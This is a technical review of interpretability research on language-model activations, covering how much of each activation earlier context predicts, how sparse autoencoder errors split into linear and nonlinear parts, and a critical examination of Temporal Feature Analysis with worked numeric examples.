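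Even when the context matters, the projection score can be high and the forecast poor. If every new activation were an exact copy of one of 500 unrelated earlier activations, picked at random, the projection would explain 100% of the variance. The best forecast would be the average of all 500, which would explain 0.2%.

Something similar happens in text whenever a word recurs. The activation at "the" probably resembles the activations at earlier instances of "the", and the projection can use this resemblance even if nothing in the context indicated that "the" would come next. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) gives some idea of how strong the resemblance is. It compares the last activation of each prompt with the activations that single tokens produce without context. At every layer, the closest match in the whole vocabulary was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one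 more than 20% of the time. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

A held-out forecast would settle much of this. Researchers would fit one rule on some texts and score its predictions of x_t on others, without giving it x_t as input. On pure noise, the forecast would score about zero. If the rule were flexible enough, the gap between its score and the projection's would show how much of the 80% lies along earlier directions but could not have been predicted in advance.

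The paper's closest result to a forecast comes from TFA, the method that these measurements motivated. Lubana and colleagues trained TFA's predictive module to reconstruct activations without a novel code. It explained 40% of the variance on web text, 33% on code and 29% on simple stories. These aren't forecasts either, because the module uses x_t to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. But it has to learn one procedure for all texts, and its best score is about half that of the projection. Some of the drop may come from the module having only one attention layer.

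Lubana and colleagues also describe the 80% as in line with the predicted code's share of TFA's reconstruction. This agreement does not confirm the 80%, because the projection figure measures variance and the predicted code's share measures length. The predicted code explained far less of the variance.

### How similarity and dimension change along a text

The same paper measures how activations change over the course of a text using autocorrelation, the average cosine similarity between the activation at position t and the one τ tokens earlier, for lags of 5 to 20 tokens. In both models, the autocorrelation depended on the position as well as the lag, whereas in a stationary signal it would depend only on the lag.

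For comparison, Lubana and colleagues replaced the similarities at each lag with their average over all positions. This surrogate cannot vary with position, so it shows what stationarity looks like but does not test for it. Even for a stationary signal, sampling error would make the estimates vary slightly with position. A better test would check whether the same pattern appears in a new set of texts.

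A high autocorrelation also does not necessarily mean that one activation helps predict another. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their mean is subtracted.

The intrinsic dimension that rose with position in both models is, more precisely, an effective dimension. Lubana and colleagues scale each activation to length 1, compare activations at the same position in different texts, and compute

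effective dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity).

This estimates the effective dimension, 1 / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of E[x_t·x_tᵀ] and sum to 1. If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, each eigenvalue is 1/k and the effective dimension is k. One dominant direction lowers it sharply. If one direction has half the energy and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 more, the effective dimension is about 4.

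The surrogate that stayed nearly constant came from shuffling positions within each text. Shuffling mixes early and late activations at every position, so the comparison rules out upward drift in the estimator itself. It doesn't explain the growth, but some growth is expected because texts can differ in only one token at the first position and in up to 500 tokens by position 500.

The size of these values is less certain than their trend. For Gemma-2-2B on web text, the plotted values are roughly 90 to 120 in one appendix of the ICLR version and roughly 6 to 10 in another. A difference in centring could cause this gap, because a direction shared by all texts acts like the dominant direction in the example above.

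Effective dimension also differs from the manifold dimension m(x) in Proposition 4.2. A thin curve that winds through 100 perpendicular directions has m(x) = 1 everywhere, but its effective dimension can be close to 100. Growth in effective dimension is therefore weak evidence that a text's later activations exceed an SAE's budget in the proposition's sense.

### What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct

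Other regressions predict the error of an SAE, x_t − SAE(x_t). In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a matrix B that predicts this error from x_t. They called B·x_t the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

If a dictionary has a direction for "recipe" but none for "soup", the error contains the "soup" component of the activation. This error is linear because a matrix can extract that component, as long as other features don't overlap with it. If the encoder also sets weak "recipe" values to zero and passes strong ones unchanged, the error from "recipe" equals its value when that value is weak and zero when it is strong. No matrix can reproduce this rule exactly, so some of the error is nonlinear.

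The regression receives x_t itself, so "linearly predictable" here does not mean predictable from earlier text. Missing features for a document's topic and for a rare word can both cause linear error, although earlier text would help to predict only the topic.

Engels and colleagues used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. They split the tokens at random, so both sets probably came from the same passages, making this a weaker test than one on new texts.

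The matrix B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the error better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance in most cases. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage alone does not account for the matrix's predictions. If B·x_t only corrected for shrinkage, it would point in nearly the same direction as x_t, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

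The linear error was smaller in wider SAEs, which have more features in their dictionaries. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across widths when the number of active features was held fixed. In some other layers, it fell somewhat with width. To illustrate with invented numbers, a small SAE might leave 24% of the activation's variance unexplained, with 12 points linear and 12 nonlinear. A wider one might leave 18%, with 6 points linear and 12 nonlinear. The matrix would then predict a third of the error instead of half. Wider SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

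Engels and colleagues suspected that linear error consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned, while nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE's own mistakes. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Its features also scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict where a feature activates from a description of it. Both differences fit the hypothesis but are small.

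The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction during a run, the model recovered lost prediction accuracy roughly in proportion to that part's size. A slower, more thorough search for the best sparse code reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

Their simulations show that the split can count missing features as nonlinear error. The estimates of the two kinds of error closely followed the noise they had added when they built artificial activations from the features of a real SAE. But when they used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and removed some of them, they measured nonlinear error even though every error was a missing feature. With so many overlapping directions, a matrix can't cleanly separate the missing features from the rest. A large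 nonlinear share therefore doesn't prove that the missing part is nonlinear in the model.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to SAEs trained only on Gemma-2-9B's activations on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and a matrix could predict less of it. Training on one domain apparently let them learn linear features that the general-purpose SAEs had missed, which fits the idea that linear error reflects missing features.

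*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error doesn't measure whether a probe can still recover a given quantity from the reconstruction. For example, if one coordinate of an activation has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 0.01, dropping the second leaves 99.99% of the variance explained but loses everything that only the second coordinate encoded.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even zero error doesn't determine the features. Its proof uses activations that all lie along one direction, v. Let v = (1, 0, 0). An SAE can represent it with a single feature, or with two features that point elsewhere and add up to it:

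(1, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0.87, 0) + (0.5, −0.87, 0).

Another SAE could use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) instead. All of these reconstructions are perfect apart from rounding. Tilting the pairs further from v can make one SAE's features almost perpendicular to the other's.

### Subtracting what the current token predicts

Dooms and Wilhelm remove the part of the activations that the current token predicts without its context, rather than the part that can be predicted from the past. They were concerned that SAEs use much of their dictionary for common tokens. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used SAE for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

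Their remedy is to add a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

reconstruction = W_dec·z_t + b_dec + lookup(token t).

Each vector in the table starts as a scaled copy of the activation that the model computes when only a start-of-text marker precedes the token. Training then adjusts the table and the SAE together. The encoder still receives the full activation, but the code only has to reconstruct the part that the table doesn't supply.

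On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. On Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, they measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The table reduced the rise at all three layers they tested:

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary TopK SAE | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
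| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

Those SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm consider too few. In their GPT-2 SAEs with a lookup table, fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any single token. In a small blind rating, the features of the TopK version scored higher for complexity, 3.0 against 1.7 on a five-point scale.

The lookup vector isn't the best prediction from the token, because the table and dictionary are trained together to minimize the loss. A plain regression would predict each token's average activation over many contexts. It would be natural to report the variance this explains alongside the variance explained by a forecast from the past.

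Engels and colleagues used token identity to predict the length of the SAE error in Gemma 2 9B. In the first few layers, token identity predicted it better than a linear probe on the activation did. In later layers the probe was much better, so how well an SAE reconstructs a token's activation in those layers depends largely on the token's context.

A token baseline splits the earlier "Photosynthesis" example in the opposite way to a forecast. It removes much of the topic at the word that introduces it, but leaves the topic in the remainder at "the" a few words later.

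The shares of variance that context and the token each explain needn't add up to 100%, because context also predicts the token. Suppose an activation is the sum of a context value and a token value, each +1 or −1 equally often, and the two are equal 90% of the time. The activation has a variance of 3.6. Given the context value c, the best prediction is 1.8·c, which has a variance of 3.24. Context alone therefore explains 90% of the variance and, by symmetry, so does the token alone. In general, we can't infer either share from the other.

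## Temporal Feature Analysis: the algorithm and its training

The regressions described so far fit a predictor first and then examine what it failed to predict. TFA learns a predictor and a sparse dictionary for the remainder together, so what each represents depends on the other. Lubana and colleagues call the method "Temporal SAE" in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. Bhalla and colleagues use almost the same name for a different method, which trains some SAE features to stay similar across neighbouring tokens.

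### The algorithm

TFA builds both parts of an activation from one dictionary D:

x_t ≈ D·z_p,t + D·z_n,t.

Lubana and colleagues compute the predicted code z_p,t and the novel code z_n,t in five steps, written here with a single attention head:

1. Encode each activation up to position t with the dictionary: u_i = ReLU(Dᵀ·x_i).
2. Compare the current code u_t with each earlier code u_i, and turn the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1: a_i ∝ exp((W_Q·u_t)·(W_K·u_i)), for i < t.
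3. Add up the earlier codes with those weights to get the predicted code: z_p,t = Σ a_i·W_V·u_i.
4. Decode the predicted code and subtract it: r_t = x_t − D·z_p,t.
5. Encode the remainder with an ordinary SAE encoder: z_n,t = σ(Dᵀ·r_t), where σ is TopK or BatchTopK.

The weights come from a standard attention layer, with the query computed from u_t and the keys from the earlier codes. Lubana and colleagues describe the result as a convex combination (a weighted average) of past data. This description is exact only if W_V leaves the codes unchanged. A learned W_V can turn one feature into another, for example an earlier opening bracket into an expected closing bracket. The predicted part can therefore lie outside the span of the earlier activations, unlike the projection behind the 80% figure.

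Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention layer together to minimize

L = (1/T)·Σ_t [ ‖x_t − D·(z_p,t + z_n,t)‖² + λ·R(z_n,t) ].

The penalty R applies only to the novel code. With TopK or BatchTopK, the encoder limits the number of active features, so R is zero and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Nothing limits the number of active features in the predicted code. Lubana and colleagues concede that even the novel codes may not be independent over time, and suggest allowing controlled correlations in future versions.

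### One token, step by step

The two-number activations from the first example are enough to run the algorithm by hand:

x₁ = (4, 1), x₂ = (4, 3), x₃ = (5, 0).

In this example, the dictionary has the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0, −1). W_V leaves the codes unchanged, and the weights are computed from the dot products divided by 10.

| Step | Result for x₃ |
|---|---|
| Encode | u₁ = (4, 1, 0), u₂ = (4, 3, 0), u₃ = (5, 0, 0) |
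| Compare | u₃·u₁ = 20 and u₃·u₂ = 20, so both weights are 0.5 |
| Predicted code | (4, 2, 0), which decodes to (4, 2) |
| Remainder | (5, 0) − (4, 2) = (1, −2) |
| Novel code, one active feature | Dᵀ·r = (1, −2, 2), so the encoder keeps the 2 on d₃ |
| Reconstruction | (4, 2) + (0, −2) = (4, 0) |

The reconstruction misses x₃ by (1, 0). A second active feature in the novel code would have removed that error.

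In the predicted code, d₂ is active with value 2, although x₃ has no component in that direction. The novel code cancels this with d₃. So a feature can be active in the predicted code without being present in the activation, and a novel feature can be a correction to the prediction. Someone labelling TFA features from the texts that activate them would have to consider both possibilities.

### How the current token affects its own prediction

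In Lubana and colleagues' equations, the keys come only from positions 1 to t−1. Without this mask, the layer could attend to position t, copy x_t, and leave nothing for the novel code. But x_t still supplies the query, so the "predicted" part is not computed from the past alone.

If x₁ and x₂ stay the same but the current activation changes to (0, 5), the dot products become 5 and 15, and after division by 10 the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The predicted part changes from (4, 2) to (4, 2.46). A forecast from the past alone would not have changed. The second number rose because the current activation has a large second number.

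The caption of a schematic in the paper describes TFA as projecting x_t onto a direction derived from the context, which would also rescale the predicted part to fit x_t. The current token would then determine the length of its own prediction as well as its direction. For x₃ = (5, 0), this changes nothing, because the remainder (1, −2) is already perpendicular to the prediction (4, 2). For x₃ = (0, 5), the projection shrinks the prediction from (4, 2.46) to (2.23, 1.37). The equation for the predicted code does not show this rescaling, but it would explain why the paper describes the two parts as orthogonal, since subtraction alone doesn't make the remainder perpendicular to the prediction.

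Leakage from the current token into the predicted code is mostly limited to selecting among things the context already contains. Suppose a recipe lists chervil among its ingredients, and 200 tokens later "chervil" appears again where "parsley" was more likely. A forecast from the earlier tokens alone would favor parsley. TFA's query comes from the activation at the second "chervil", so it can find the first mention and put the herb's identity into the predicted code. If chervil had not appeared before, the attention layer would have no earlier code to copy that identity from, and most of it would have to go into the novel code. The predicted code is therefore closer to what earlier positions can supply once the current token is known than to what a reader could have expected.

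The leak probably grows with the length of the context. At position 3 the layer has two weights that must sum to 1, so only one is free. At position 500 it has 499 weights, of which 498 are free, although the query and key matrices restrict which combinations it can reach.

One could measure the leak by taking the query from x_{t−1} instead of x_t. The attention layer would then predict x_t from earlier activations only, and the drop in its reconstruction score would show how much x_t had contributed. None of the reported reconstruction scores use this version.

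### Training and reconstruction

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three standard SAEs on activations from 1 billion tokens of the Pile. They trained the SAEs themselves because published ones gave very inconsistent results depending on their source. They scaled the activations to an expected length of 1 and used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to 0.0009 after a short warm-up. Each run needed one H100 GPU.

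The preprint gives the Gemma-2-2B layer as 15 in its experimental setup, but as 12 in the training appendix, the discussion of layer choice and the analysis of the dictionary. Layer 12 is almost certainly right, because the ICLR version's appendix and the public demonstration of the trained model also use it, and both versions of the paper assign layer 15 to Llama-3.1-8B. Counting from zero, layer 12 is about halfway through Gemma-2-2B, and layer 15 is about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B.

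The main measure of reconstruction is normalized mean squared error (NMSE), for which lower is better:

| Model | Simple stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| TopK SAE | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 |
| TFA | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 |
| TFA's predictor alone | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

TFA is somewhat better than the BatchTopK SAE on stories, equal on web text and slightly worse on code. Both explain 72% to 79% of the variance, and they are within a percentage point of each other on all three.

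This is a weaker result than it looks, because the models don't have equal resources. In a plot of sparsity by position, the novel code and the BatchTopK SAE both use roughly 160 to 260 active features per token. TFA also has an attention layer and an unrestricted predicted code, yet it reconstructs web text no more accurately than the SAE. Lubana and colleagues present the comparison as a sanity check, and it does show that splitting the activation reduces reconstruction accuracy little or not at all. Judging whether the split is a good one requires other evidence.

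### Why the predicted part is long but explains little variance

Lubana and colleagues also scored each part of the trained TFA model separately. The predicted part makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's norm but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. The novel part makes up 20% to 26% of the norm and explains 64% to 66% of the variance.

An artificial signal whose activations alternate between (2, 1) and (2, −1) gives nearly the same pattern. If the predicted part is always (2, 0), the novel part is either (0, 1) or (0, −1). The mean activation is (2, 0), the variance is 1, and each activation has a squared length of 5.

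| | Artificial, predicted | Artificial, novel | Web text, predicted | Web text, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the norm | 80% | 20% | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| Normalized squared error on its own | 1 | 4 | 0.49 | 4.28 |
| Variance explained on its own | 0% | 100% | 17% | 66% |

The artificial shares are shares of squared length. The published shares probably are too, since they add up to between 99.7% and 100.2%, as the squared lengths of two nearly perpendicular vectors would.

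The scores of the novel part look contradictory. By the usual formula, a reconstruction that explains 66% of the variance has an average squared error of 34% of the variance. Yet its NMSE of 4.28 means that the error is more than four times whatever the score divides by, and the usual divisors, variance and average squared length, are both too large for that. The likeliest explanation is that the variance score ignores constant errors:

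variance explained = 1 − var(x − x̂) / var(x).

In the artificial signal, the error in the novel part is always (2, 0). A constant error has no variance, so this formula scores the novel part at 100%, while the usual formula would score it at −300%.

Lubana and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the signals change. NMSE measures average reconstruction, so a slow contextual signal dominates it, while variance measures changes from token to token. But the artificial signal has no slow context, only a constant. A vector that is nearly the same for every token in every text could account for much of the predicted part's 80%. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the shares would show how much. The constant can't account for all of it, because the predicted part does explain some variance.

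If the variance score works this way, the published figures also say something about how the parts relate. For two parts p and n that add up to the reconstruction,

explained(p + n) = explained(p) + explained(n) − 2·cov(p, n) / var(x).

On web text this is 0.79 = 0.17 + 0.66 − 0.04, so the covariance between the parts is about 2% of the total variance. It is about 1% on stories and about 2% on code. The two parts are therefore nearly uncorrelated across tokens, which is useful and not something the loss directly enforces.

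Lubana and colleagues found that the errors left by the two parts were nearly perpendicular, and took this to suggest that the parts capture separate information. But perpendicular vectors can carry the same information. For example, if one part were (a, 0) and the other (0, a), a could be recovered exactly from either one.

The two codes rely mainly on different features, although the design did not assign them this way. About 2,000 dictionary elements contribute to the predicted code, and the remaining 8,000 or so contribute mostly to the novel code. The predicted code has many active features, but its effective rank is only about 20 to 30, meaning that the features vary together along a few dozen directions. The novel code has an effective rank of about 400. In preliminary experiments, Lubana and colleagues gave each code its own dictionary from the start and found similar effective ranks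 and a slightly lower loss. They also narrowed the attention matrices to force a low rank, and reconstruction stayed about the same.

Some of the predicted code's smoothness may come from the averaging in the attention layer. If the layer weights 100 earlier tokens equally, adding one more changes the average by only about a hundredth of the difference between the new code and the old average. A smooth predicted code is therefore not enough to show that the model's own representation of context is smooth. Learned attention can be much more selective than an equal average, so the amount of smoothing can vary.

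### Two codes competing for one signal

The reconstruction error depends only on the sum of the predicted and novel parts, so it doesn't determine how the activation is divided between them. For example, the activation (2, 1) could be divided into a predicted part (2, 0) and a novel part (0, 1), or into a predicted part of zero and a novel part (2, 1). Suppose the dictionary has only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the novel code may use one feature, only the first division reconstructs the activation perfectly. If it may use two, both do. The boundary between "predicted" and "novel" therefore depends partly on the sparsity budget, which the researcher chooses.

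The prediction-only model gives an idea of how much this matters. Trained without a novel code, the predictor explained far more variance than the same component does inside the full model:

| Variance explained | Simple stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained alone | 29% | 40% | 33% |
| Predicted part of full TFA | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| Novel part of full TFA | 64% | 66% | 65% |
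| Full TFA | 73% | 79% | 75% |

On web text, the predictor thus explains 23 percentage points less variance when trained jointly with the sparse code than when trained alone. Most of that variance presumably ends up in the novel part. The novel code therefore contains material that the predictor could have supplied but that a sparse code could represent just as well, in addition to what the context can't supply.

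Lubana and colleagues describe three phases of training, which are consistent with this account. At first the novel part dominates, because reconstructing an activation directly is easier than assembling it from earlier ones. As the dictionary improves, prediction becomes easier and the balance between the parts becomes chaotic. In a successful run, the predicted part then dominates, and the novel part's own NMSE rises to a high value. The total loss falls smoothly throughout, so its curve alone does not show these changes.

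Some runs had a fourth phase, in which the novel part suddenly dominated again and made the predicted part useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama. Switching the novel code from TopK to BatchTopK made training on Llama completely stable. Lubana and colleagues don't explain why. BatchTopK's more flexible sparsity budget might have helped. Because a low total loss doesn't show that TFA has found a split, one has to check the two parts separately.

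As a more principled remedy, Lubana and colleagues suggest two losses, inspired by the Kalman filter:

L_pred = ‖x_t − D·z_p,t‖² and L_novel = ‖r_t − D·z_n,t‖².

L_pred trains the predicted part to reconstruct the whole activation, and L_novel trains the novel part to reconstruct only the remainder. Since r_t is x_t − D·z_p,t, L_novel equals TFA's present reconstruction error. The proposal therefore changes little unless L_pred carries enough weight, or unless training stops L_novel from adjusting the predictor. In the second case, the predictor would have the same objective as the prediction-only model and might approach that model's 40% on web text. The novel part would then have to represent less of the predictable material.

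Separate losses would not stop information about x_t from leaking into the prediction through the query. A Kalman filter computes its forecast before the new measurement is available, whereas TFA uses x_t to compute its prediction. To match the filter, TFA would need changes to both the loss and the query.

### Deeper layers

At layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 81% of the way through the model, TFA's predicted part no longer dominated the norm, and the novel part eventually explained most of the signal. Lubana and colleagues don't consider this a flaw. They argue that late layers have to turn the accumulated context into a prediction of the next token, so the model probably discards contextual information that could interfere. If so, the assumptions of standard SAEs might suit late layers but not early and middle ones.

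This explanation is plausible, but the learning curves could also reflect failed training. The novel part also took over in the unsuccessful Llama runs at the middle layer, where changing the encoder fixed the problem. Training the predictor alone at layers 15 and 26 would help separate the two explanations, because the predictor would have no novel code to compete with. If it scored much lower at layer 26, the activations there would be harder to assemble from earlier ones. Similar scores would point to the training procedure.

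The Llama results are also more tentative, since the SAEs for that model had not finished training. Lubana and colleagues did little tuning and expect better variants to follow. They mention using a richer predictor than a single attention layer, or keeping an ordinary SAE encoder and building the temporal assumption into the sparsity penalty.

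## Tests of Temporal Feature Analysis on texts with known structure

Many different splits can reconstruct an activation equally well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that TFA has found a good one. Lubana and colleagues therefore ran TFA on texts with known structure and checked whether the predicted code followed that structure. They compared the predicted code with the novel code and with ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Some results come from inspecting plots, some from measurements, and one from intervening on the running model.

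| Text | Seen in plots | Measured | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Clusters that match events | Similarity within and across events; accuracy under noise; similarity to slow and fast halves | None |
| Garden-path sentences | Clusters that fit the correct parse | Similarity between phrases | None |
| Random walks on a grid of words | The shape of the grid | None | Edits aimed at each of nine words |
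| Dialogue | User and assistant apart | How much one conversation's path winds | None |

Lubana and colleagues leave the random walks, and with them the only intervention, out of the ICLR version of the paper.

### Stories with abrupt events

For the main story test, Lubana and colleagues gave GPT-5 three examples and had it write 50 stories in which events change suddenly. In one, two girls look at the night sky, and then one opens a laptop and types a Python program. Most stories have fewer than 150 tokens. GPT-5 also labelled the events, and the researchers checked by eye that the event boundaries made sense.

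The researchers computed a code for every token, subtracted the mean code, and took the cosine similarity between every pair of the resulting codes. With the predicted code, tokens from the same event were on average much more similar than tokens from different events. A plot of all the pairs showed square blocks that roughly matched the events, with smaller blocks inside them. The novel code and most of the SAE codes gave low similarities both within and across events.

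Abrupt events are an easy case because a change from prose to Python, for example, alters the vocabulary, syntax and layout all at once. This test doesn't show whether the predicted code would also reflect a subtler event, such as a character changing her mind.

Lubana and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic short stories. Clustering on the predicted code grouped tokens from the same part of the story, while clustering on the SAE codes tended to group repetitions of the same word, such as "and", wherever they occurred.

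Lubana and colleagues also projected the codes into three dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and traced each story's path from token to token. They scored the paths by tortuosity, which is lower for straighter paths. For one story, they report 2.8 for the predicted code, 98.2 for the novel code, 76.9 for the raw activations, and between 86.9 and 1,069 for the SAEs.

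Lubana and colleagues liken the smooth path of the predicted code to "temporal straightening", which neuroscientists have reported in recordings from people following a story. The path of the raw activations, however, winds nearly as much as that of the TopK codes, so the smoothness is a property of the predicted code rather than of the activations as a whole, and the SAEs did not remove smoothness that the activations already had.

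The scores are also fragile. In its simplest form, tortuosity is the length of a path divided by the distance between its ends. If Lubana and colleagues used that form, a path whose ends are close together would get a very high score, which might explain why BatchTopK scored 1,069 on a story where TopK scored 86.9.

### What averaging alone would produce

Because TFA's attention layer averages earlier codes, the main alternative explanation for these results is that any averaging would have produced them.

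If the activations were independent random vectors, the average of the last ten at each step would still follow a smooth path, even though the text had no structure. Successive averages would share nine of their ten vectors, so their correlation would be 0.9. For averages k steps apart, the correlation would be 1 − k/10, reaching zero at k = 10.

Distance also affects the comparison of events, because two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two tokens from different events. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for comparing models that predict brain activity, includes a baseline that isolates this effect. It gives each time point a set of features that ignores the content and makes similarity depend only on distance:

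similarity(i, j) = exp(−|i − j| / ℓ).

For a story of five 30-token events, with ℓ set to 30, this formula gives an average similarity of 0.73 within events and 0.22 across them. Subtracting the mean would lower both numbers but leave the gap. Any code that changes gradually should therefore show a large difference between within-event and across-event similarity. A fairer comparison would hold distance fixed, for example by comparing pairs ten tokens apart within one event with pairs ten tokens apart that straddle a boundary.

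The noise test has the same weakness. Lubana and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the activations before computing the codes, then measured the share of the clean activations' variance that the reconstructions explained. This share fell more slowly for TFA than for the SAEs, where it dropped to about zero at some noise level. The blocks in the predicted code also became coarser as the noise increased. Lubana and colleagues explain that noise tends to switch off weakly active features, which brings out the temporal structure that remains.

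An SAE uses only one noisy vector at each token, while TFA can average over many. If the activations have a length of about 1, noise with standard deviation σ = 0.02 in each of their 2,304 coordinates has length 0.02·√2,304 = 0.96, nearly as long as the activation itself. Averaging 25 tokens with independent noise would cut that length to 0.19. Any method that averages should therefore be less affected by noise than a standard SAE, whether or not it has found events.

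Lubana and colleagues compared TFA with SAEs, raw activations and a version of TFA trained without a novel code. They did not report the obvious control, which is to run the same tests on a moving average of the activations or of ordinary SAE codes. Luo and colleagues did add moving averages to trained SAEs, but as a baseline for their own method.

The version without a novel code comes closest to such a control. It has the same attention layer as full TFA, so its codes should be about as smooth if averaging were the whole explanation. Lubana and colleagues found that blocks and events did appear, but the paths wound considerably more and the clusters were less crisp. So the smoothness depends on training as well as on the architecture. However, the predicted code in this version also has to reconstruct the quickly changing part of the activation. In full TFA, the novel code does this, so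 the predicted code can be smoother.

The blocks are better evidence against a plain moving average than the smooth paths are. Five tokens after an event changes, half of a ten-token average still comes from the old event, so a moving average should produce blocks with blurred edges. TFA can switch faster because its weights depend on the current activation. In the plots, the attention weights also form blocks that seem to match parts of events, so the layer is not simply averaging the most recent tokens.

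But an average can be selective without being a prediction. For example, an untrained, fixed formula could weight each earlier activation by its similarity to the current one. If the resulting average produced equally sharp blocks, they would show that activations within an event resemble one another, a fact about the model that can be discovered without TFA.

Texts with artificial joins would help separate these possibilities. Luo and colleagues made such texts by joining sentences from different documents. This preserves continuity within each sentence but removes any subject that continues across sentences. A code that follows the subject should change at every join, while a long moving average should lag behind. *Crosscoding Through Time* provides another test, TempBench, which is a set of synthetic and real-world tasks for methods that look for temporal structure.

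### Slow and fast halves of the signal

To measure what each code captures, Lubana and colleagues split the activations of a story by frequency into halves of about equal energy. They set the boundary at a tenth of the highest frequency that a sequence of tokens can carry, so the slow half contains patterns that take about 20 tokens or more to repeat.

They then made a table of token-to-token similarities for each half and each code, and compared the tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 for tables that match up to scale and 0 for unrelated ones.

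| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

This is the clearest quantitative result in the paper. The two TFA codes show nearly opposite splits between the slow and fast halves, while the SAE codes mix both and contain more of the fast half.

A moving average would also do something close to this. A ten-token average preserves 94% of the amplitude of a pattern that repeats every 50 tokens, but only 14% of one that repeats every four. Subtracting the average from the activation therefore leaves a remainder weighted towards the fast half. It is not known whether a moving average would reach 0.75 on real activations, but this would be easy to test.

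The test also measures speed rather than predictability, so high similarity to the slow half doesn't show that the predicted code captured what was predictable.

### Garden-path sentences

Readers of "The old man the boat" usually take "the old man" as a noun phrase, which leaves the sentence without a verb. It makes sense only if "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning "crew". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads readers towards the wrong interpretation.

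Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate 50 such sentences, each 20 to 40 tokens long, and an unambiguous control for each. Some controls change the subject, as in "The sailors man the boat". Others add punctuation, as in "The old train, the young fight". In plots of individual sentences, clusters of the predicted codes matched the correct parse, with "man" as the verb, while clusters of the SAE codes matched the misleading one.

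For a measurement, Lubana and colleagues averaged the codes over the subject phrase ("The old"), the verb ("man") and the object phrase ("the boat"), and compared the averages. They reasoned that nobody can identify the correct parse until the object arrives, so the model has to keep every valid parse in the same representation. From this they derived two expectations:

- The similarity between verb and subject should be about the same in the ambiguous sentences and the controls.
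- The verb should be much more similar to the object than to the subject.

Lubana and colleagues report these similarities, with one number for each of the two sets of sentences:

| Code | Verb and subject | Verb and object |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.46, 0.26 | 0.96, 0.77 |
| TopK SAE | 0.09, 0.38 | 0.78, 0.75 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.05, 0.44 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| Novel | −0.06, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.52 |
| Predicted | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.85, 0.79 |

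Every code meets the second expectation in both sets, including the SAE codes that supposedly reflected the misleading parse. Only the predicted code also meets the first, so the case for TFA depends on that code's similarities staying the same when the ambiguity is removed.

It isn't clear that the codes should stay the same. After "The sailors", the word "man" is almost certainly a verb, whereas after "The old" it looks like a noun. A code that reflected the model's current interpretation should differ between the two. The large changes in the TopK and BatchTopK codes, which Lubana and colleagues treat as a flaw, might reflect this difference.

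Averaging can also meet the first expectation without any syntax. Suppose each word in "The old man the boat" has its own vector, perpendicular to the others, and the predicted code at each word is the plain average of the vectors before it. The verb's code then has a similarity of 0.71 to the subject's and 0.79 to the object's. The numbers are the same for "The sailors man the boat", because the calculation depends only on the words' positions. The gap is smaller than the one Lubana and colleagues found, but it is in the expected direction.

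A more basic problem with reading a parse from these clusters is that a word's codes cannot depend on the words after it. "The old man the boat" and "The old man the boat belongs to is my uncle" start with the same five words, but "man" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations on those five words are the same in both sentences. TFA and the SAEs don't use later positions either, so their codes are also the same. A clustering of the five words can therefore match the correct parse of at most one of the sentences.

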